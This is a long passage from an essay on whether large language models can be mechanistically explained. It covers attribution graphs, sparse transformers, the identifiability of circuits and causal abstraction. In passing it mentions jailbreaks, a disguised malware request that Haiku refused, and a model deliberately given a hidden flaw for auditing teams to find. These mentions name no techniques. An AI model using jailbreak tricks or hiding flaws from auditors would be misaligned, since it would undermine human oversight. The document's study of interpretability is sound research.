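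Some of the other checks are weaker evidence. In certain cases the researchers' way of intervening guarantees that one feature will affect another as the graph predicts, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that researchers supply the concepts when they label and group features, and can then mistake those concepts for the model's own. The researchers fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects, which answers part of this objection. Although people chose the label "Texas", the model itself produced the answer "Sacramento" after the swap, which shows that the group of features has the role the label suggests in this prompt. The swap does not show that "Texas" describes everything those features do, and one of them responds mainly to law and government in the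 state.

Results were less consistent in an arithmetic example from Ameisen and colleagues. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one set of features for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

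### How many prompts the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. Pafla and colleagues attribute a figure of about 35 per cent to the two Anthropic papers, but the original figure is a quarter. That figure is a rough one based on the judgement of Lindsey and colleagues, and it does not mean that they understood a quarter of the model. They add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of its mechanisms.

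The method often fails when the important computation happens in the attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining. When Haiku is asked which year the Second World War ended and given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, it chooses B. The graph traces this choice to a feature that marks the correct option, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Another prompt contained a request for malicious software that had been scrambled to disguise it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

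Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the corrected replacement predicts the effects of disturbances in general. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the replacement and the original model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of roughly 37 degrees). Over several layers, the predictions became much worse. They therefore think their accounts may be broadly accurate, but that the details could be improved considerably.

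Each graph also explains only one token. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. At that rate, explaining a 300-token reply would take 300 to 600 hours, even if the method worked for every token.

Researchers outside Anthropic quickly adopted the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, including researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended it.

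### Networks trained to have smaller circuits

Developers could also train networks to be easier to read. Gao and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. For each of several simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text about equally well. A circuit with one-sixteenth as many parts has about 1/256 as many pairs of parts that could interfere with each other.

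When Gao and colleagues removed only a circuit's nodes from the network, performance on the task dropped severely. These networks therefore seem to have nothing like the backup heads that kept GPT-2 small working without its name movers. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they wanted by including more connections, so a more accurate explanation is still a longer one.

Sparsity reduces capability because a weight fixed at zero cannot store anything the network learns. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes these models as retaining "some language modeling capability". Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models with similar prediction errors, so worse text prediction alone does not explain the sparse models' smaller circuits. But the comparison does not show that a highly capable model could be equally sparse.

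Gao and colleagues also tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, linear maps that translate the activations of one model into those of the other. Training rewards good predictions even when the computation switches between sparse and dense layers. A researcher might find a circuit in the sparse model and translate it into the dense one. As with the replacement model, the researcher would still have to check the result by intervening in the dense model.

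*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models one at a time, far more than in dense models. It also counts the zero weights as explained, because their role is trivial, and concludes that a large fraction of all the weights has an explanation. This count can overstate how much of a network is understood. If 99 per cent of the weights were zero and researchers could explain half of the others, 99.5 per cent would count as explained, although half of the non-zero weights would still be unexplained. The same weight can also belong to several circuits and contribute something different to each.

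### Whether the unexplained part grows with the model

Developers have built larger models, but much of the opacity of smaller ones remains. Researchers roughly understand the tiny addition network, but GPT-2 small has not become transparent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), published seven years after the model's release, still investigates why it fails on some of the same indirect-object sentences. The paper reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent, far below the 99.3 per cent reported by Wang and colleagues, who counted a success whenever the right name scored above the other one. Their circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but most of its other behaviour remains unexplained.

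Whether larger models are also more opaque depends on how the unexplained part changes with size. Suppose researchers cannot explain 20 of the 100 mechanisms in a network. In a network with 10,000 mechanisms, the number they cannot explain would be 20 if it stayed constant, 2,000 if the share stayed constant, and 4,000 if the share doubled. The claim that opacity grows with scale is more interesting if it means that the unexplained share grows, since even a constant share of a larger network contains more mechanisms.

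The main results differ too much to settle this by lining them up:

| Network | What the explanation covers | How well it fits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network for addition modulo 113 | Every input | A simple formula fits 433 of 512 neurons | The other 79 neurons |
| GPT-2 small | One task, with 15 templates | 87% of the average margin | The feed-forward layers and most other behaviour |
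| Anthropic's 18-layer model | Varied text, through 10 million features | The same next token on 50% of selected prompts | Attention patterns and a reconstruction error of about 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | One token at a time, through 30 million features | Insight on about a quarter of prompts | Attention patterns and a reconstruction error of 21.7% |

Only the last two rows use the same measure. Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features as the test model's, yet its reconstruction error was almost twice as large, so the unexplained share grew on this measure. But two models are not enough to establish a trend, and the error also depends on how much effort goes into the transcoder, since larger transcoders had smaller errors for each model. The comparison suggests that a larger model needs a larger transcoder to reach the same accuracy, but does not show how much larger.

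Ameisen and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding features to a transcoder, along with signs that larger transcoders predicted the effects of disturbances slightly less well. They also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model says the word, and features in larger transcoders covered fewer, so a more accurate account of the model requires more features.

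The circular algorithm for addition modulo 113 needs five frequencies, whereas 2,931 features are prominent when Anthropic's 18-layer model adds numbers below 100. The counts are not strictly comparable, because the tasks differ and a transcoder may split one mechanism into many features. Still, nobody has reduced the 2,931 features to an algorithm that a person could follow with a pocket calculator.

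Some evidence suggests that larger models may be easier to explain. Ameisen and colleagues used Haiku for their addition example because its patterns were clearer than those of the smaller model. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku shares more of its features across languages than a smaller, less capable model does. If larger models reuse general mechanisms more often, an explanation of one mechanism would cover more of their behaviour. However, Wang and colleagues' first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version of the model they studied, suggested more complicated behaviour, because some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to either name.

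The evidence moderately supports the view that the unexplained share of a model grows when researchers analyse larger models with roughly the same effort. It rules out the view that the unexplained part stays the same size and so becomes negligible as models grow. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, likewise judge that methods for explaining these models are still far from accounting for all their behaviour. But the share that today's tools leave unexplained does not measure what people could ever explain, and only a limit on what people could ever explain would make large models essentially opaque.

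## Whether a large model has a description short enough for humans

Such a limit would exist if every sufficiently accurate account of a large model were too long for anyone to take in. Nobody has proved or disproved that this is the case.

Whether a large model has a short description depends on how much error is acceptable. If ε is the largest error allowed, raising ε can never make the shortest acceptable account longer. "The model continues text plausibly" is very short and very inaccurate, while an account with ε = 0 would have to reproduce every score exactly. People who disagree about whether a short description exists may have different values of ε in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar point with a saying they credit to Dmitry Vaintrob, that people interpret a network only at some scale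 of precision. They add that one must also choose how to measure precision.

### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a name to the conjecture on which they think the field depends, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It concerns any intelligence "with implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class", and it has two versions:

- *Strong*: everything important for the behaviour of such an intelligence is human-understandable.
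- *Weak*: most of its important behaviour is human-understandable.

By implicit explanatory knowledge, Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean that the mechanisms of a network that generalises already contain the reasons for its outputs, even if nobody has stated them. They concede that a network may instead have memorised answers or learned faulty heuristics. Their term "explanatory complexity class" draws on an analogy with computer science. A universal Turing machine, a simple abstract model of a general-purpose computer, can simulate every other Turing machine, and they would like to show that some intelligences can similarly understand any other in their class. They leave the definition of these classes to future work and acknowledge that they don't argue for the truth of the principle.

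Ayonrinde and Jaburi do argue that interpretability research needs the weak principle. A model may use concepts that people don't have, which is no great obstacle if people can learn them with effort or a good translation. They reserve the term *alien concepts* for those that nobody could translate into human terms. They do not see how interpretability research could proceed if a model relied mostly on such concepts, so a convincing case against even the weak principle should lead researchers to reconsider what they work on.

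This is right if success means explaining most of a model, but researchers can have narrower aims. A team that only wants to know whether a model recognises its test questions could succeed even if 90 per cent of the model's other concepts were alien.

The principle also doesn't guarantee a description short enough for a human to survey. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow the human "sufficient time", along with memory devices, cognitive tools and concise explanations. Their analogy has the same limitation, because a Turing machine that can simulate a supercomputer may take vastly longer to finish. Even if a human could understand everything in a large model given 5,500 years, the model would still be essentially opaque by Durán and Formanek's standard, which is based on what a human can do in a lifetime.

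Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit several other limits. No general procedure can find the best explanation for every model, every kind of data and every purpose. Researchers also bring assumptions to their work. For example, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are sparse and lie along straight lines. An explanation of a model may not explain a product built around it, which may include other models and external tools. An accurate low-level account may also not translate into a higher-level one, just as nobody knows in general whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from particle physics.

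### A terabyte and a paragraph

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components and of weak, nonlinear connections between them. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons.

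But meteorologists do have short, useful descriptions of the weather, such as pressure and temperature. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and can, for example, make a model more honest. Kästner and Crook count this method as mechanistic interpretability in a broad sense, although its inventors present it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. The comparison with weather is therefore a reason to start at a higher level, but it doesn't show whether a short description exists at that level.

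Hendrycks and Hiscott argue from the size of the models. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits into a person's short-term memory is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to compress the model about a billionfold. They add that if this were possible, developers could probably make the model itself far smaller.

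But a paragraph is a very strict standard. A person who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would read 1.2 billion words in a 40-year career, or about 7 gigabytes of text. By that generous measure, a one-terabyte model would have to shrink only about 140-fold. Reading is much easier than understanding, so the true requirement lies between these figures.

Large files can also contain short algorithms. The addition network's method fits on a page, though its weights would not. As Hendrycks and Hiscott's reasoning implies, a far smaller program could replace the network, but this does not show that the short description is wrong. Their reasoning is stronger for language models, because these are expensive to run and developers have good reason to look for a much smaller equivalent.

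A language model also stores facts that can't be derived from a rule. Researchers might explain in a page how a model retrieves a person's birthplace, but to predict its answers for a million people they would also need a list with a million entries. Similarly, someone can understand how a telephone directory works without learning the numbers in it. Much of a large model's size could come from storing such facts, in which case a description of its mechanisms might be short but would not be enough to predict its answers.

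Hendrycks and Hiscott's strongest argument concerns unusual inputs. They accept that researchers can compress a model a great deal by identifying its main features, but they think this loses the many edge cases that no simple rule gets right, and that risks often arise in these cases. If a model gives 100 million replies a day and a short account correctly predicts 99.99 per cent of them, the account would still mispredict 10,000 replies a day, perhaps including those that matter most.

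Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, cites a mathematical result with a similar conclusion, the Complexity Gap Theorem, which states that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. The basic idea is easy to reconstruct. Let K be the length of the shortest program that gives exactly the model's outputs. An explanation shorter than K that also gave exactly those outputs would itself be a shorter program, which contradicts the definition of K, so L(0) = K. This argument does not establish how large K is, and the size of the weights file does not indicate it. For example, a one-line program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder gives every answer that the addition network gives. The argument also does not show that a slightly inaccurate explanation has to be long.

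### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Cheng tries to rule out a complete explanation by contradiction:

1. Suppose someone could fully explain a large language model.
2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that completely described its behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules would be functionally equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
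5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the first step.

Expert systems were the dominant approach to AI in the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists and wrote their knowledge as IF-THEN rules. Cheng infers that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly the ones that such rules cannot capture.

The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. In the third step it means any set of readable rules, of any origin or length. The evidence for the fourth step concerns only the rules that people managed to write by hand after talking to specialists. The failure of those handwritten rules does not show that rules recovered from a trained network would be equally weak.

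A language model's own arithmetic is a set of rules exactly as capable as the model. A ReLU neuron already follows an IF-THEN rule: if its total input is positive, it outputs that total, and otherwise it outputs zero. Anyone could write out the other operations in the same style, and a patient reader could follow each line, but there would be too many lines for a person to read.

| Set of rules | Written by hand | Short enough to survey | As capable as the network |
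|---|---|---|---|
| An expert system from the 1980s | Yes | Yes, at least for the team that wrote it | No |
| A language model's arithmetic, one rule per operation | No | No | Yes |
| The circular algorithm for addition modulo 113 | No | Yes | Yes, for its one task |
| A short account of a whole language model | No | Yes, by definition | Unknown |

Cheng comes close to conceding this when discussing Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. Each of Ding's cuts depends on the angle of his wrist, the wear of the blade, the gap between the bones and many other factors. Cheng grants that a thick enough manual could in theory list every case for an apprentice, but considers this impossible in practice. This objection is about the manual's length, which the proof by contradiction does not address.

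Cheng also argues that human language and logic are discrete while networks are continuous, so any description of a network loses information. But a digital computer stores every weight and activation with a finite number of digits, so its calculation is discrete too. Finite formulas can also describe continuous curves exactly, as with the sines and cosines in the addition network.

Cheng also argues that a language model could not explain itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from fully describing itself. The theorem is about which statements a consistent system of arithmetic can prove. It does not prevent a program from printing its own complete source code, and programmers write such programs as an exercise.

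A weaker version of the argument still holds. People tried for years to write compact rules for expert skills and mostly failed, which is some evidence that no such rules exist. This evidence is limited because experts often cannot explain how they do what they do. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, we can know more than we can tell. Interpretability researchers do not have to rely on such explanations, since they can measure and alter every part of a network.

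Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that no set of rules covers everything. Rules could still cover 99 per cent of a model's valuable behaviour, so it does not follow that the valuable part and the unexplainable part are the same. Cheng nevertheless values partial results, and recommends that researchers look for local causal understanding and try to reduce the most dangerous blind spots.

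### Concepts that nobody has yet

A description can also be too long because its readers lack a concept. Someone who knew no trigonometry could list the weights of the addition network but could not summarize their pattern in a line. The time it takes to understand an explanation therefore includes the time to learn its concepts as well as the time to read it. A concept that takes ten hours to learn and saves an hour each time it occurs is worth learning if it occurs more than ten times.

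Florian Boge separates two dimensions of opacity in deep learning. One concerns *what* a network has learned from its data, and the other concerns *how* the network changes its function in response to the data. He considers the "how" dimension continuous with the opacity of simulations, since both result from complexity, and the "what" dimension special to deep learning.

Boge's example is a test with simulated particle collisions, in which physicists gave a deep network only basic measurements, such as the momentum of particle tracks. The network did almost as well as when they also gave it quantities that physicists calculate from these measurements, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed. Simpler methods depended much more on the extra quantities. The physicists concluded that the network was learning by itself what those quantities capture. They could recognise this because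 they already had a concept of mass. Boge worries that in exploratory research a network may use a pattern for which no scientist has a concept, so a successful prediction could remain unexplained for a long time.

Kästner and Crook reply that forming new concepts is an ordinary part of science, and that researchers can invent the ones they lack. Researchers also borrow concepts from other fields, as Olah's team did when it took the idea of a recurring "motif" from systems biology. Kästner and Crook see little reason to think that networks contain structure so alien that humans fundamentally cannot grasp it, though they admit that much depends on what "grasp" means. They regard what a network has learned as one of the questions interpretability research sets out to answer.

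The history of science only partly supports them, because it records the concepts people formed and nobody can list the ones they failed to form. Researchers also risk finding familiar concepts too easily, as Pafla and colleagues warn in their criticism of hand-labelled features. They add that neural networks were originally appealing partly because nobody had to divide the world into categories in advance.

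Kästner and Crook answer the objection that large models have too many parameters by arguing that one pattern can involve many parameters and recur many times, which would greatly reduce the effective complexity. How much it would fall depends on how similar the copies are. Suppose a model has a million circuits and each takes an hour to understand, for a total of 500 working years. If the circuits are variations on a thousand motifs, understanding the motifs takes half a year, and spending one minute on each variation takes about eight more years. Repetition would help much less with stored facts, because nobody can infer one person's birthplace from another's.

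Kästner and Crook also expect some findings to carry over between models. They cite an argument by Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins that systems which perform complex tasks efficiently should tend to converge on similar solutions. If so, an explanation of one language model would make the next one easier to explain, although someone would still have to check that the two models match.

Kästner and Crook add that researchers can gain important benefits without explaining a model all the way down to its parameters. This is plausible, but it answers people who consider interpretability useless. Elsewhere they say that the field aims at *holistic* explanations, which capture the entire functional structure of a trained model. The usefulness of partial explanations is not evidence that a surveyable holistic explanation exists.

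### What the laboratories hope for

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the best-known optimist. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which he published in April 2025, describes a long-standing goal of building something like a precise MRI scanner that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". He expects interpretability to become a sophisticated and reliable way of diagnosing problems within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

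Researchers might detect most problems without a complete account of the model, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without understanding the whole body. Amodei mentions that one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But he also hopes that looking inside models might make it possible to block *all* jailbreaks, the tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. Researchers would need an account that covered every input to know that no jailbreaks remained.

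Google DeepMind became less ambitious at about the same time. In March 2025 its researchers announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had been their leading approach. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, who welcome the decision, the results had been disappointing, and the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. DeepMind's interpretability team later called its programme "pragmatic" and put progress on concrete problems ahead of the complete reverse-engineering of networks. Disappointing results from one tool are weak evidence that there is nothing for a better one to find, but they are a good reason for a laboratory to spend its money elsewhere. Cheng's 2026 advice to concentrate on local understanding supports a similar shift.

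### Short accounts of each behaviour but not of the model

Suppose every behaviour of a large model has a short explanation, but the model as a whole does not. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. If there were five million and each took an hour to understand, one person could understand any circuit they chose, but only 80,000 of them, or 1.6 per cent, in a 40-year career.

The model would then be essentially opaque by Humphreys' definition, which requires only that a person cannot know *all* the relevant elements. The strong version of Explanatory Optimism, "Everything important is human-understandable," may mean that each important thing could be understood by someone, or that one person could understand all of them together. On the first reading, it could also be true of this model.

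About 63 people could divide the five million circuits among them, if the circuits did not interact. They could explain almost any particular reply after the fact, which would be valuable when something had gone wrong. Guaranteeing that the model will never do a certain thing would be much harder. They would have to examine every circuit and how the circuits combine, unless some feature of the network let one check cover many cases, as in the proofs about networks that pick the largest of four numbers.

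They would also have to know where one behaviour ends and another begins. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that seemed to carry out one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts did less well. If a small change of format counts as a new behaviour, the number of short explanations may grow far beyond five million.

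A hierarchy could still let a person survey the whole model at a coarser level. Five million circuits fit into 50,000 groups of 100, these into 500 larger groups, and these into five. A person could start from the list of five and reach any circuit by reading three more lists of 100 entries each. This would work only if every group had a function that someone could state briefly and the groups interfered very little with each other. The top of the hierarchy would then be a short description of the entire model, but it would have a large ε and leave out the edge cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

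## Whether the right mechanism can be identified and found

A short description of a large model would be of little use if nobody could find it or tell it apart from rival descriptions that fit just as well. The second problem is whether an explanation is identifiable, meaning that enough evidence would single it out. For circuits, the question is whether the usual tests would leave exactly one explanation even if researchers knew every weight and could try every input.

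### Several circuits for one behaviour

In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied whether the right mechanism can be identified in networks so small that they could enumerate every candidate explanation. The networks computed Boolean functions, which turn zeros and ones into a single zero or one. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recounts, the team tried two strategies. One was to find a circuit that reproduced the network's behaviour and then work out its algorithm. The other was to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Neither strategy led to a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

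A network with four hidden neurons is enough to show how this happens. Suppose it has to decide whether two inputs, x and y, differ. Each input is 0 or 1, and the hidden neurons are

a = ReLU(x + y), b = ReLU(x + y − 1), c = ReLU(x − y), d = ReLU(y − x).

The network's score is ½a − b + ½c + ½d, and it answers "different" if the score is above ¼.

| x, y | Full network | a and b alone | c and d alone |
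|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both pairs of neurons give the right answer on every input, though they share no neurons. Each pair is minimal, because removing either neuron causes a mistake. The first pair computes "at least one, but not both", while the second computes "x without y, or y without x". Even the first pair can be read in more than one way, because neuron a takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, and so could stand for either "at least one input is on" or the number of inputs that are on.

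Suppose a researcher deletes neurons one at a time, putting back only those whose removal causes a mistake. They would be left with c and d if they started by deleting a, but with a and b if they started by deleting d. Either result would pass the tests of faithfulness and minimality. Only a completeness test, like the one Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small, would show that the network still works without the reported circuit.

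Similar ambiguity occurs in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that varying the inputs for a fixed task produced different circuits in Pythia models (a family of openly published language models) with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits were interchangeable in function, so their differences did not show that the model used different mechanisms. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons like those a published demonstration would present as the circuit and tested every subset of each group. In three families of language models, alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

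Interchangeable circuits are a mild problem, since a person who picks any one of them will still be right about what the model does. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found circuits that were not interchangeable in function, which is a more serious problem. Miller and colleagues had already shown that a circuit's score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. The newer study varied seven defensible analytic choices and traced their effects through to a statement for a regulator. Its results imply that two careful analysts could submit conflicting accounts of the same model.

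### What it means for a network to run an algorithm

Part of the difficulty is that "the network runs this algorithm" is a vague claim. Causal abstraction makes it exact. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention overrides one of these rules, for example by holding a variable at a chosen value. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if there is a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's such that, for every intervention in a specified set,

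translation(result of the network after the intervention) = result of the algorithm after the matching intervention.

The algorithm must therefore predict what happens when a researcher changes the network's internal values, as well as what the network does when left alone.

Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. The correct answer is yes for two circles followed by two stars, and also for a circle and a star followed by a square and a moon. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results.

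To test whether a network uses this algorithm, a researcher runs the network on two circles and two stars and replaces the activations for the first comparison with those from a run in which the first pair differed. The algorithm predicts that the answer will change from yes to no. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

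In earlier work on a network trained for this task, Geiger and other researchers could not find separate groups of neurons that represented the two comparisons. They could separate the comparisons only after rotating the activations, which means replacing the neurons' values with certain weighted mixtures of them. The comparisons corresponded to directions involving many neurons, as features do in superposition.

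Whether a network counts as running an algorithm therefore depends on which translations researchers permit. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the danger of permitting too much with a circuit that compares the first pair of objects and then computes the final answer directly from all four. No part of the circuit compares the second pair, but researchers can infer the result of that comparison from the first comparison and the final answer. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too. If the translation may include this inference, the circuit counts as implementing the algorithm with two comparisons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a perfect match of this sort also doesn't reveal where in the network each variable is represented.

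### When every algorithm fits

Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that simple accounts of computation are trivial, because with a loose enough mapping almost any physical system runs almost any program. Many philosophers hoped that causal requirements would solve this problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that causal abstraction alone does not. Under fairly mild assumptions, if researchers may use any invertible translation of each layer's activations, however complicated, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task.

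Two of these assumptions matter most. The first is that different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input. A complicated enough translation can then recover the entire input from the activations and compute from it the value of any variable in any algorithm. The second is that at every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer. The translation can then turn the result of any swap into activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm predicts. Under both assumptions, the translation contains the algorithm, and the network only has to pass on information. The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that it solves the task.

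The proof covers only networks that solve the task, but in experiments Sutter and colleagues also aligned algorithms with networks that could not. The task was to complete sentences with the right name, which Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. Sutter and colleagues trained translations between this algorithm and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. With a flexible non-linear translation, the interchange intervention accuracy was perfect even for untrained models of every size, with random weights.

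An untrained model has no method for choosing the right name, so the perfect score must come from what the translation learned. The same score on a trained model is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the algorithm. If a method scored 97 per cent on a trained model and 95 per cent on a random one, at most two points could be attributed to training. The effect was milder on the task with two pairs of objects, where Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible translation scored over 80 per cent on a small untrained network.

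These results most directly threaten the justification for circuit claims that depend on a trained translation. Wang's team swapped the outputs of whole attention heads without training a translation, so the algorithm they described could not have come from one. Their circuit still has the other problem, that different circuits may pass the same tests.

### Simpler translations and unfamiliar names

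One remedy is to allow only simple translations. Linear translations, such as rotations, can mix activations but cannot contain a whole algorithm. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose during training roughly in line with the model's own performance, as one would expect if they measured something about the model. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly.

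However, a researcher who permitted only linear translations would miss some real mechanisms. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, for example, use non-linear representations in which a vector's size stores a symbol's position and its direction stores the symbol's identity. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of translations a dilemma, because a narrow class may miss the real mechanism while an unlimited class finds any mechanism one looks for. They know of no principled way to choose a class in between. They also admit that linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, and that they cannot formally justify their impression that the linear results are more trustworthy.

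*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear translations link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one experiment, this produced a spurious pathway through which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are more restricted, but they failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible translation.

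Prediction is a better safeguard, because a translation that has merely memorised which activations go with which names should fail when the names are new. Sutter and colleagues trained translations on one set of names and tested them on another, and accuracy fell to a low level. But in their main experiments, the translations had worked on examples held back from training. Holding back examples is therefore not enough if they resemble the training examples too closely. The test examples have to differ in a respect that matters to the proposed algorithm. An algorithm that uses only the order of the names should work for any names, so unfamiliar names are a fair test of it.

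Geiger and colleagues likewise think that questions about which algorithm a system runs are best studied through generalisation and prediction. This approach also helps when a network almost matches an algorithm. Suppose the two give the same output on 9,999 inputs out of 10,000. A second algorithm, which adds an exception for the remaining input, fits perfectly, so by the strict definition the network runs the second one. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the first may still be the better explanation, since simpler algorithms may be more useful for prediction. Using the first also allows a researcher to call the odd result a mistake, whereas under the second it counts as correct.

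A preference for simpler explanations cannot always single one out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model with two minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other. Swapping them leaves the model unchanged, so any preference that respects this symmetry must rank them equally.

### Whether more than one explanation can be true

Williams and colleagues criticise the assumption that there is a "One True Decomposition", a single natural way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. Similarly, sparse autoencoders of different sizes divide a model into coarser or finer features, which is a defect only if one division has to be the correct one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

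Pluralism works well when the explanations are compatible. In the four-neuron network, a and b compute the answer, and so do c and d. Reporting both pairs is correct, and the only mistake would be to claim that one pair is the whole mechanism. But pluralism cannot reconcile explanations that contradict each other. The Clock and the Pizza make different predictions about the inputs to the same neurons, so they cannot both be right about those neurons.

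Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that each model has one ideal explanation of its behaviour. They distinguish *behavioural* faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation produce the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory* faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate values to match the model's activations at every layer. An account of a and b alone is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful, because it leaves out the activations of c and d. Their standard would rule out many of the rival circuits but not all the rival interpretations, since someone still has to translate between the explanation's concepts and the activations, and Sutter's problem arises in that translation.

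A network can have several valid explanations without being essentially opaque. Everything about the four-neuron network is known, yet no fact about it determines which pair is the real circuit. The question itself is faulty, so no knower of any kind could answer it. A realist, however, believes that a network runs one particular algorithm, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a realist needs evidence that singles that algorithm out. If two incompatible algorithms passed every possible test, the realist would have to accept that nobody could know which one the network runs, for reasons unrelated to the limits of the human mind.

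### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even when there is a right mechanism, researchers still have to find it. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> groups of ten neurons, and a machine that tested a billion groups every second would need more than eight million years to test them all. A clever method might avoid most of this search, so the number of groups does not prove that the task is hard. Computational complexity theory studies whether such methods can exist.

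In complexity theory, a problem counts as tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be *checked* in polynomial time. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for one of them would yield fast methods for every problem in NP. Almost all computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

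Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classified many questions about circuits by how hard they are for a computer to answer. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are layered networks of neurons without attention. Transformers contain such networks as their feed-forward layers, so the results also concern the search for circuits of neurons in language models.

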